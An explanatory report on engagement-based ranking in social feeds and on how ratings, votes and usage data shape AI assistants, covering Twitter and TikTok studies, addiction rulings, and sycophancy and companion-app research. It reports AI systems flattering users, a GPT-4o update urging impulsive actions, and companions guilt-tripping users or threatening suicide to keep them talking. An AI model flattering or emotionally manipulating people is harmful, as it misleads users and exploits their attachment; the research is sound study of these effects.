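| Chance of a like | 20% | 5% |
| Chance of a comment | 2% | 10% |
| Chance of a share | 0.5% | 4% |
| Score | 0.20 + 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.31 | 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.75 |

The user is four times as likely to like the photo, but the political post scores more than twice as high.

Real platforms predict more actions than this. In April 2023 Twitter predicted ten, including replying, reposting and staying on a post for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). Platforms usually add survey-based measures of quality, though behavioural data still dominate (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025, *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents*).

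More accurate predictions would not make these scores a better guide to what people value. If thousands of people can't help stopping at videos of car crashes, the system will predict, usually correctly, that similar people will stop too.

### How one view leads to more of the same

Suppose a feed shows a woman 100 videos a day, and on the first day 10 of them are celebrity gossip. She stops at 60% of the gossip videos and 30% of the others, so that day she stops at 6 gossip videos and 27 others. If the feed sets each day's mix to match her stops the day before, the share of gossip grows every day.

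| Day | Gossip videos out of 100 | Videos she stops at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 33 |
| 2 | 18 | 35 |
| 3 | 31 | 39 |
| 4 | 47 | 44 |
| 5 | 64 | 49 |
| 6 | 78 | 53 |

By the sixth day gossip fills most of her feed, although she is no keener on it than at the start. The platform's figures have also improved, since she now stops after 53 videos instead of 33. This would happen whether she loves gossip or wishes she could ignore it. If she loves it, the feed has served her well.

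A real system is less crude. It can track the share of each kind of video she stops at, which stays at 60% for gossip, so it need not count the extra gossip it shows her as evidence that her interest has grown. It can also deliberately mix in other material. But 60% is still higher than 30%, so gossip keeps an advantage, and the more of the feed it fills, the fewer chances she has to show an interest in anything else.

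In its 2025 risk assessment for the EU, TikTok acknowledged that recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing may harm their well-being even when every video complies with its rules (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*).

The strength of the loop varies in practice. Studies that Milli and colleagues review found that viewers often reached extreme political channels on YouTube through subscriptions and links from other sites, so some were already looking for those channels. Before these studies, many people thought that YouTube's recommendations led viewers there step by step.

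### The Twitter audit

Between 11 and 27 February 2023, Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's ranking algorithm gave people the posts they said they wanted. They recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown each person, and hid the posts while collecting them. The researchers also collected the ten newest posts from the accounts each person followed.

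Participants then read all of these posts in random order. For each one they judged how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author was, and reported how the post made them feel. If they considered it political, they also said how it affected their view of each political side. Finally, they said whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter.

The newest posts were the baseline because they reflect each person's own choice of whom to follow. If the algorithm's posts are angrier, those choices alone can't explain the difference. But someone might prefer the angriest posts from the accounts she follows and have no way to ask for only those, so the researchers asked about every post.

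The differences in the table are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Measure | Algorithm's posts compared with the newest posts |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Anger the author expressed, political posts only | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Partisanship of political posts | +0.24 |
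| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of their own political side | +0.08 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see posts like it, all posts | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see posts like it, political posts only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site when the algorithm chose their posts than when they saw the newest posts first. Yet participants rated the algorithm's selection only slightly higher overall, and rated its political posts lower. The researchers had expected the algorithm to make readers happier and less angry, reasoning that companies test their rankings for what brings people back. But readers felt more of all four emotions measured, including anger.

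The political result is good evidence that people engage with posts they would rather not see, though the survey has weaknesses. Participants may have said they didn't want to see an angry post because that seemed the respectable answer, and judging twenty posts one by one is unlike scrolling past them. The sample was younger and more Democratic than American Twitter users in general. Some participants may have followed accounts because the algorithm had once recommended them, so the baseline may partly reflect the algorithm too. The audit covers only two weeks in February 2023, five months before Twitter became X, so its figures can't be taken as measurements of a feed in 2026.

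Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same twenty or so posts. They scored each post 1 if the participant wanted to see posts like it, 0 if the participant was indifferent and −1 if the participant did not want to see posts like it, and kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed contained more happiness and less anger, sadness and anxiety than the algorithm's, and was less partisan and less hostile.

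But almost all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing posts by the reader's political opponents and posts that attacked the reader's own side. Posts that attacked the other side stayed about as common. Ranking by what people say they want could therefore show them more of what they already believe.

The small pool of posts may explain part of this result. The algorithm had picked about half of them for engagement, so there may have been few civil posts from the other side. Posts could also receive only three possible scores, so many tied, and the researchers broke ties at random. When they broke ties against hostile posts instead, hostility fell sharply and readers saw no more posts from their own side. The participants had rated the tied posts equally, so this improvement came from the researchers' judgement that hostility is bad.

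### Automatic and deliberate behaviour at Facebook

Agan, Davenport, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2023) studied a similar contrast at Facebook. They argued that biases are more likely to affect fast, automatic behaviour than deliberate choices, so an algorithm that learns from automatic behaviour, such as lingering on a post, would learn the biases. Their evidence, as Milli and colleagues summarise it, was that ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group than ranking by stated preference did. Mullainathan also co-wrote the paper on the impulsive and reflective selves, so that model and this study are not entirely independent.

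On Twitter, ranking by stated preference had the opposite effect on political groups. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side deliberately as well as automatically. Someone might be dismayed to learn that she lingers longer on posts by people of her own race, but content to avoid posts from the other party. If so, asking people what they want will reduce a bias only when they disapprove of it. The two platforms and their pools of posts also differ, so the contrast doesn't show that this explanation is right.

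### When engagement tracks value

The Twitter audit also contains some evidence in favour of ranking by engagement. Participants rated the algorithm's posts slightly higher overall, and reading them made people happier as well as angrier. Wanting emotional content need not be a weakness. A football fan may want posts that make her anxious before a match, and someone who cares about a war may think it right to read things that upset her.

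Behaviour can also reveal something that people couldn't yet have reported in a survey. Brown describes Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and bisexual characters. Brown cautions that users can't see why they get a recommendation, so a man who lives in a gay neighbourhood might see similar suggestions because of his address and draw a false conclusion about himself.

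The best recent evidence on what a recommender adds comes from Netflix. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) models the choices of two million American users, assuming that each person watches either one of about 7,000 films and series each day or none. It then simulates what would happen if Netflix replaced its current recommender.

| Replacement | Change in viewing |
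|---|---|
| Random suggestions | −16% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% |
| A personalised method that Netflix used ten years earlier | −4% |

In an experiment, Netflix randomly showed people more or less of certain categories. The model's predictions of how people would switch between titles had a 0.86 correlation with the results.

Zielnicki and colleagues also asked why people who are recommended a title are more likely to watch it than an average user who isn't. About 51% of the difference arises because they were more likely to watch it anyway. Another 42% arises because the recommendation influences them more than it would an average user, and only 7% comes from the general effect of showing anyone a title. This is evidence against the idea that viewers simply watch whatever they are shown. It is less clear why the right recommendation has such an effect. A viewer may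 learn about a film she will love, or be tempted to watch when she had meant to go to bed.

The study's data record only whether someone watched a title for a set number of minutes, so Netflix could not use them to distinguish a documentary that changed someone's mind from a series that kept her up until 2 a.m. The researchers cite earlier findings that engagement correlates strongly with long-term satisfaction and with whether customers stay, but they decline to make precise claims about how much the recommendations benefit users. Their restraint is to their credit, since five of the six worked at Netflix and held a financial stake in it, and the sixth was a paid contractor.

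Renewing a subscription is better evidence of value than watching another episode, because people can decide to renew when no episode is about to start. But a renewal covers the whole service, so it shows little about which programmes were worth the time, and some people renew only because they forget to cancel. Free apps have no renewals to use as evidence.

People can also gain a great deal from something they use too much. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) cite estimates that a single social media platform gives American users from $50 billion to more than $300 billion of value a year, even though they found in their own research that many people use social media more than they would choose in advance.

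### Addictive design before a jury

Allcott and colleagues distinguish addictive features from merely engaging ones. Users would choose in advance to do without an addictive feature, although they use it in the moment. An engaging feature makes people want to allow themselves more time on the app. Both can increase use, and Allcott and colleagues think courts and lawmakers need more research on how to tell them apart.

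In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury in *K.G.M. v. Meta* found Meta and Google negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages. The plaintiff is a young woman who says she became addicted to the platforms as a child, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Thousands of similar suits were pending, and hers was the first to reach trial.

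Jurors in a negligence case decide whether a company failed to take reasonable care and whether that failure harmed the plaintiff. They can do this without working out which of her hours online she would endorse, so the verdict offers no general test for separating compulsive use from valued use.

In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta appealed in July and, according to AP (2026), is challenging the jury's finding that it designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being.

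### The European Commission and TikTok

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In February 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, preliminarily found that TikTok had not done enough about infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its personalised recommendations. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) describes these features as shifting users' brains into "autopilot mode". The Commission also thought TikTok's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss.

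The Commission criticised TikTok for ignoring signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. In the two-selves model, by contrast, a user who opens the app often probably values it, because the reflective self decides whether to visit. The two interpretations differ on whether people open TikTok deliberately, and we can't tell that from the number of visits.

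On 6 November the European Commission issued preliminary findings about TikTok's recommender itself. Officials told journalists that, to their knowledge, no regulator had taken such action against an engagement-based feed before (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with a kind of content, the more of it the feed recommends. Investigators chose to study videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips, which they thought became harmful through repetition.

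Commission investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. They concluded that TikTok's attempts to vary the feed were ineffective, that refreshing it helped only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. The Commission keeps its test methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them, so outside researchers can't check the results.

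TikTok rated the remaining risk as medium, partly based on how many rule-breaking videos it had removed. Isola points out that this number can't show whether TikTok's main safeguard works, because that safeguard is meant to space out videos that break no rules.

The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to users' explicit preferences and to stop relying on viewing time (Chan 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). The Twitter audit gives this remedy some support, since ranking by stated preference reduced anger and sadness. But the remedy would not help someone who asks for dieting videos and then watches hundreds of them. Protecting that person requires a limit on repetition. Such a limit overrides what the person asked for, so it has to be justified by the harm it prevents.

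TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and can respond before the Commission makes a final decision. If the Commission confirms the findings, it can fine the company up to 6% of its annual revenue.

In September the Commission also proposed the KIDS Act. According to Galissaire's *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (2026), it would forbid social media and video-sharing platforms to operate in ways "intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors". The act's examples include autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks. Martin reports that the act would also stop platforms from relying only on engagement signals when they recommend content to children, and that officials said the TikTok investigation had inspired this provision.

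The Commission has since also proposed a Digital Fairness Act. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) point out in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that these two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Under the KIDS Act, a regulator would have to prove only that a design was likely to encourage compulsive use, not that any particular child's viewing was compulsive. The regulator would still need to decide how much use is excessive, and it couldn't determine that from viewing time alone for a child who enjoys every minute.

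## User ratings and comparisons in the training of AI assistants

Feeds learn mostly from what people do while scrolling, whereas the developer of an AI assistant can show someone two answers side by side and ask which is better. This rules out several of the explanations that make a twelve-second view hard to interpret, because the person sees both options, nothing plays automatically, and an interruption delays the vote without changing it. Comparisons would largely solve the problem with clicks if it came only from inattention and habit.

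But an answer can appeal to someone for a reason they wouldn't endorse, and their vote raises its score all the same. Developers use the term "preference model" for the network that learns to score answers from such judgements. Sharma, McCain and colleagues note in *Who's in Charge?* (2026) that developers now also train assistants on examples generated from written principles, but that human feedback remains central. This feedback comes from three sources.

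| Source | What developers record | How appeal can stand in for value |
|---|---|---|
| Paid raters | Which answer to a stranger's question a rater prefers | An answer can look good to someone who will never act on it |
| Users' votes | A thumbs-up or thumbs-down in the user's own chat, or a choice between two answers | An answer can please the person it flatters before they find out where its advice leads |
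| Usage | How much people use the assistant, and whether they come back | People may return out of attachment or guilt, not because it helped |

### Paid raters and strangers' questions

A paid rater compares replies to a stranger's question, so she has little reason to crave either one. But she never learns whether the advice worked. If a man asks whether he was right to stop speaking to his brother, she can see how kind and confident each reply is, but not whether the brothers are still estranged a year later.

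Some of the closest evidence on such judgements comes from an experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI system to agree with people or flatter them too much. The experiment used four posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The top comment on each post blamed the poster, but OpenAI's GPT-4o took the poster's side. Each of the 804 participants read one post, imagined being the poster, and then read an AI reply that either supported or blamed them.

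Participants who read the supportive reply rated its quality 9% higher on average than the others rated the critical one, and they put their likelihood of using the model for similar questions 13% higher. None of them had a personal stake in the quarrel, so people can evidently favour flattery aimed at someone else. The participants had to put themselves in the poster's place, so a professional rater might keep more distance. Each participant also saw only one reply, and a rater who saw both might notice that one of them ignored the other side of the quarrel.

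Instructions to raters don't seem to solve the problem. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that developers had explicitly trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On artificial prompts, it sometimes gave a higher score to the answer more likely to distort the user's beliefs or to take over decisions that depended on the user's values.

### Votes on one's own chats

A user who rates an answer in her own chat knows her situation and what she was hoping for, unlike a stranger rating the same answer. She also has more reason to enjoy being told she is right.

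Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of this in conversations with Claude, an assistant made by Anthropic, which employed two of the four researchers. They used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to examine 1.5 million chats for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a chat would lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really theirs, or act against their values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand chats, but were more common when people discussed relationships or their lifestyle. In a separate set of chats that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up votes than the average chat.

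In some of these conversations, users repeatedly asked for the exact words to send to a romantic partner, and appeared to send them unchanged. A few later expressed regret, in phrases such as "it wasn't me", which is close to how Frankfurt's unwilling addict might describe taking the drug. A vote cast when the assistant produced a fluent message could have recorded approval, and the developer might never have learned of the regret.

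The higher approval has other possible explanations. People who vote may differ from those who don't, and the tool estimated the risk of harm, not whether harm occurred. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that people may have a lasting wish to defer to someone else. A man who finds emotional letters painful to write may ask an assistant to write one and still be glad later that he did.

User votes seem to have done damage on a large scale through an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the company began releasing on 24 April 2025 and began withdrawing on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

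For this update, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. In its early assessment, the company said that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the votes probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's account does not include a test of the same update without the votes, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the shift the votes caused.

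User approval also misled OpenAI when it decided whether to release the update. The company gave the model to a small number of users and looked at their votes, their choices between answers and their patterns of use. The users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive response. It later called this "the wrong call". If votes reward flattery during training, they are likely to reward it again in a trial, so a trial that relies on votes can't be an independent check on the training.

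User feedback was also one of the signals OpenAI monitored in the two days after the release, when it recognised the problem. People may like a flattering answer and still object to an assistant that constantly flatters them.

### Do people prefer flattery?

The GPT-4o update changed several things at once, so it can't show which changes users liked. Experiments can vary flattery alone. In a second experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people each recalled a quarrel from their own life and discussed it for eight rounds with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed one version to treat the person's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified.

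People again rated the flattering version 9% higher for quality and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. Those who used it also rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who used the critical version, and were 10% less willing to make amends. Participants described the two versions as objective or fair about equally often. Most people would presumably endorse consulting an unbiased adviser about a quarrel, and some who used the flattering version thought they had. Asking them whether they endorsed the conversation would not have revealed the mistake.

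One weakness of this experiment is that it compared flattery with condemnation. The result shows, unsurprisingly, that people prefer an assistant that takes their side to one that blames them, but it doesn't show that they prefer flattery to a balanced response.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, included a balanced alternative. They had 500 people briefly discuss a personal situation with three unlabelled versions of one model, in random order. One version affirmed their views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. Asked which one they would most want to continue talking to, 54.6% chose the affirming version, compared with the third expected by chance. If the other two had split the remaining choices equally, the usual choice model would predict that people choose the affirming version over either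 of them about 71% of the time. A preference that consistent would raise the score of affirming answers.

People who chose the affirming version were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. So the result depends on what voters are asked to judge. If a developer asks only which answer is better, each voter has to decide whether to judge the advice or the feeling of being understood, and the vote doesn't record which they judged.

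Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Most had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas with one of the three versions, and a control group had none. Afterwards, users of the affirming version were less satisfied with their real social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. The effect is small, and ordinary chats might have less effect, because the researchers had chosen dilemmas in which the person was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Still, the 500 people who voted after a few minutes could not have taken such an effect into account.

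The evidence does not suggest that votes will push assistants towards unlimited flattery. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared an unaltered model with three versions instructed, respectively, to put accuracy before agreement, to be gently supportive, and to agree even at the cost of accuracy. About 200 people each discussed three contested policy questions with one of the four versions, and another 198 each received feedback from one of them on emails they had written.

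| Version | Agreement with the user's stated view | Accuracy when a user kept pressing for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| Ordinary behaviour | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Strong flattery | 89.5% | 8.7% |

These figures come from standard tests of the model. In the experiments with people, participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and trusted it less than the ordinary one. But neither flattering version did significantly better than the ordinary one. With about fifty people per version in each study, the researchers could have missed a modest difference. If there was none, votes would give a developer little reason to add flattery to such a model, but a reason not to remove it. The quality of the finished emails didn't differ significantly between versions, so the lower ratings did not reflect worse results.

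### Four weeks with a warmer or colder assistant

Soon after withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. The best evidence on how much short-term feedback and long-term satisfaction can differ comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025).

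The researchers studied relationship-seeking, which includes joking, expressing feelings, claiming to have had human experiences and showing interest in getting closer to the user. A language model turns a conversation into long lists of numbers before it produces an answer. The researchers trained another such list, called a steering vector, for an open model, Llama-3.1-70B. Adding the vector at one stage of this process makes the model seek a relationship, and subtracting it makes the model avoid one. By adding or subtracting all of it, half of it or none, they made five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. Users can often talk a model out of a manner set by a developer's written instructions, but participants couldn't easily do that here. Stronger relationship-seeking also made the model more sycophantic, so warmth was hard to separate from flattery.

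The researchers recruited 2,028 UK adults, matched to the census by age, sex and ethnicity, and randomly assigned each to a version. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned half of them to discuss personal and emotional topics and half to discuss British politics. Another 1,506 people talked to one of the versions in a single session and answered questions again about a month later.

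After every conversation, participants rated how engaging, likeable and helpful the model was, from 0 to 100. In the first session, the warm versions led the cold ones by 11 points for engagingness. The warm versions' engagingness ratings then fell by 0.17 points a session, while the cold versions' rose by 0.19. By session twenty, the lead had shrunk by 62%, to about 4 points. A developer who collected ratings only on the first day would have overestimated the lasting lead by a factor of almost three. The warm versions were still ahead at the end, so later ratings would have reduced the reward for warmth without reversing it. People never found the warm versions noticeably more helpful than the cold ones.

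Other measures rose, including what the researchers call separation distress. Every Friday, participants rated how far they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", and users of the warm versions averaged 6 points higher. This distress increased over the month for everyone, but faster the warmer the version. By the end, users of warm versions also rated themselves about 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future, after adjusting for their ratings at the start. Among participants who had only one session, warmth had no detectable effect on this likelihood a month later.

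Kirk and colleagues interpreted these results using the distinction between wanting and liking from addiction research. They treated the Friday sadness as a measure of wanting and the daily ratings of engagingness and likeability as measures of liking, then sorted participants by whether each rose or fell during the month.

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| Sadness at the end of the week rose | 45.2% | 23.0% |
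| Sadness at the end of the week fell | 13.8% | 18.1% |

Among all participants in the four-week trial, including those who talked to cold versions, 23.0% had a rise in sadness and a fall in liking. The researchers call these changes signals of dependency formation. They calculated that talking to a warm version instead of a cold one produced one additional such person for every 23, a difference of about four percentage points. When they compared people who discussed emotional topics with a warm version to people who discussed politics with a cold one, it was one additional person for every 11. The researchers sorted people only by whether each measure rose or fell, so a small rise in sadness counted the same as a large one.

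Sadness is also a doubtful measure of wanting, because in Robinson and Berridge's theory people can want something without feeling anything, like the cocaine users who favoured a dose they couldn't feel. People can also be sad at the end of a good holiday even though nothing compelled them to go. The trial fixed the number of sessions and paid people to attend, so it couldn't show whether anyone would have come back more often than they meant to. At most, the result shows that some people grew more attached to a model while enjoying it less.

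The researchers' one measure of behaviour was whether participants chose to spend extra unpaid time saying goodbye to the model at the end of the trial. The 44% who did had reported more sadness than the rest, 65.6 points against 35.9. But the warm versions didn't produce significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version, some perhaps out of politeness.

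Kirk and colleagues point out that attachment can deepen as excitement fades in a good marriage. They worry because participants also felt less understood by the AI as the weeks passed, particularly with warmer versions, and because the month brought no measurable gain. On standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, loneliness and social connection, users of warm and cold versions ended up about the same. Warm versions put people in a slightly better mood right after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the month. A month may be too short to change how lonely someone is, and because every participant talked to an AI, the trial can't rule out that warm and cold versions helped equally.

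Warmth, like flattery, appealed to people only up to a point. They liked the moderately warm version best and became most attached to it, while the warmest version put some of them off. Kirk and colleagues rated the warmth of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that it had risen steadily. In warmth, the typical 2025 model was a little over halfway between the unaltered Llama model and the moderately warm version.

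### Companions and the people who value them

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a third of participants had used AI for companionship, social contact or emotional support in the previous year, most of them through general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. Nobody paid them to do so. Many of them might reasonably object to the suggestion that an attraction to warm AI needs explaining, because they may value the company and say so on reflection.

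*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reviews experiments in which talking to an AI companion temporarily relieved loneliness, about as much as talking to a human stranger and more than watching YouTube. The relief lasted through a week of daily use but did not build up. Users of the companion app Replika said they felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, and they expected to mourn its loss more than the loss of any other technology, though less than the loss of a pet. In one survey, 3% of Replika users said the app had helped keep them from killing themselves. An isolated man who talks to a companion every night, and is glad that he wants to, resembles Frankfurt's willing addict at most, and may not be addicted at all. If assistants should supply what people endorse, a developer who makes the companion colder because the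 man finds it so attractive is working against that aim.

A user can endorse a companion without endorsing everything it does to keep the conversation going. De Freitas cites an audit of five major companion apps, all of which used emotional manipulation when people tried to leave. One companion wrote, "I exist solely for you, remember?" In tests with the general public, such messages significantly increased engagement. Suppose the isolated man enjoys half an hour's conversation and then stays for another fifteen minutes because the companion seems hurt. The app records forty-five minutes, and a developer who measures success by time spent would count the fifteen minutes he stayed out of guilt the same as the thirty he enjoyed.

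AI companions can put strong pressure on users to stay. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions when they were 18 to 25, and 13 of them also shared excerpts from their chats. The companions coaxed users to keep talking, claimed to need their care and sometimes made unwanted sexual advances. One threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. The researchers found many participants through online forums and public posts, so the study can't show how common this is, but it does show that someone may stay with a companion partly because leaving has become distressing.

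De Freitas suggests keeping the features that comfort people, such as constant availability and sympathetic replies, and removing those that exploit their wish to care for others, such as pretended distress at goodbye. Users who value companionship could still have it, and their behaviour would be easier to interpret because they would not be returning to soothe a companion that had seemed hurt.

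Even then, whether a user returns to a companion might depend as much on the user as on the product. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, surveyed 303 people who already had AI companions and asked 110 of them to talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first they saw it differently from their own companions, but by the third week their impressions of the two had begun to converge. People who are used to AI companions may form a similar bond with almost any chatbot, so a user's loyalty is not good evidence that one company's design is better than another's.

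### What developers say they aim for

Developers have said that they don't want to hold people's attention for its own sake. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave and is used in its training. In it, Anthropic tells Claude not to flatter people or try to increase their engagement or reliance, though reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn programming, but if someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude should help them find other support as well.

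This is very close to the standard of endorsement that Frankfurt and Watson discuss, and because it is a written principle, bias in users' votes does not change it. But Claude has to judge from a conversation whether the person would endorse relying on it, and someone who has chosen this kind of support can ask for comfort in the same words as someone who wishes they could manage without it.

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published three months after the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It still tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it takes this as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. That is a fair inference for someone who uses it to understand a lab result, but someone who returns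 every night for comfort could be doing so because it helps or because of the kind of attachment that grew in the four-week trial even as people's enjoyment declined.

OpenAI introduced break reminders at the same time. As in Kleinberg's model, what people do after a break could help show whether they had wanted to stay. In OpenAI's example, users see a question about whether this is a good time for a break and two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". A user who had meant to stop earlier and regretted staying could only continue or report that the chat had helped.

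## Advance limits, commitments and return visits

OpenAI's break reminder appears mid-conversation, when people may find it hardest to stop. A company could instead ask them the day before how long they want to stay, and help them keep to the answer. Economists call a restriction that people place in advance on their own later choices a commitment device. People choose it before the temptation arises, so it can provide evidence that their behaviour in the moment does not.

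### What a limit can reveal

Whether people choose to set a limit in advance can distinguish between those whose logs look the same. A present-biased viewer would block late videos the evening before, while a steadily impatient viewer would not.

The limits they chose would also distinguish Nora from Leo, whose sessions in Kleinberg's model were identical. Leo loses interest quickly but gets stuck. His best cap would be three videos, because by the fourth he is much more likely to be stuck than interested. It would raise the average value of his visits from 2 to about 4.3. Nora would set no cap, because whenever she is still watching she is probably still interested, so any cap would lower the average value of her visits.

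This works only if Leo knows how easily he gets stuck. An observer who treats the cap as a sign of what he values also has to assume that a choice made in advance counts for more than one made with the next video on the screen, and that Leo learned nothing after setting the cap that gave him a good reason to keep watching. Without those assumptions, the cap shows only that his choices conflict.

### Limits and payments on 2,000 phones

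In spring 2020, Allcott and colleagues recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads that did not mention phone use. Participants installed Phone Dashboard, an Android app that recorded every five seconds which app was on the screen. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which together took up 153 minutes of the average participant's day.

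The experiment tested two treatments, each assigned at random. A quarter of participants were offered $50 for every hour they cut from their average daily use of the six apps over 20 days, or $2.50 per hour of use avoided. They learned about the offer three weeks before the 20 days began.

| Period | Change in daily use among people offered the bonus |
|---|---|
| Three weeks before the payments | −5 minutes |
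| During the payments | −56 minutes (39%) |
| Weeks 1–3 after the payments | −19 minutes |
| Weeks 4–6 after the payments | −12 minutes |

People gave up the 56 minutes for $2.50 an hour, which suggests that they placed a low value on much of this time. The 19 and 12 minutes are evidence of habit formation, because the payments had stopped. A habit need not be bad. People who use an app less may also lose touch with friends there or forget how to find what they enjoy, and then have less reason to return.

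The phone users predicted quite accurately that their use would stay lower after the payments, but they hardly cut down in advance. In the second half of the waiting period, their reduction was only 12% of what the researchers' model implies for someone who takes full account of habit. They seem to have known about the habit but hardly acted on it. By contrast, the mothers in Gruber and Köszegi's study did smoke less before a tax rise.

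The other treatment, which offered no money, let 60 percent of participants set a daily limit for each app. Any change took effect the next day. When someone reached a limit, Phone Dashboard closed the app. Depending on their group, they could then get more time immediately, after a wait of two, five or twenty minutes, or not at all.

Access to the limits cut use of the six apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. Roughly half of that time went to other apps on the phone. In the last three weeks, 78% of the group still had limits that would have restricted their original use. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks, though 42% would give up nothing. Both treatments improved scores on surveys about addiction and well-being, and the improvement was two to three times larger among people who had most wanted to cut down at the start. One would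 expect this pattern if the limits served a wish people already had.

If people had kept strictly to their limits, their original use would have fallen by 53 minutes a day, not 22. The gap is mainly due to people extending their limits. An extension may be a lapse, or it may correct a limit that was too strict, and the number of extensions doesn't show which. The waiting times could help tell these apart. Allcott and colleagues point out that people feel less temptation when deciding whether to have more time in a few minutes than when they can have it immediately. If temptation fades quickly, a person who waits and then carries on probably has a reason to. The delay also lets people respond to events they couldn't foresee the day before, such as a message from a sister in hospital.

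### From 24 minutes to 31%

Allcott and colleagues estimated that without self-control problems people would use the six apps 48 minutes (31%) less per day. The limits reduced use by about half that amount. The rest of the estimate comes from habit, because using an app less today makes people want it less later.

The estimate of the habit effect comes from the bonus. People cut their use by 56 minutes while the researchers paid them and by 19 minutes in the next three weeks, so each minute cut in one period led to a cut of about 0.34 minutes in the next. In the period after that, the cut was 12 minutes. About 6 of those minutes follow from the 19-minute cut (0.34 × 19), and the other 6 or so come from the original 56-minute cut, or about 0.10 minutes for each minute cut. The researchers assume that the effect keeps shrinking in the same proportion, to about 0.03 and so on, which gives a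 total of 0.49 minutes of later use for every minute of use now.

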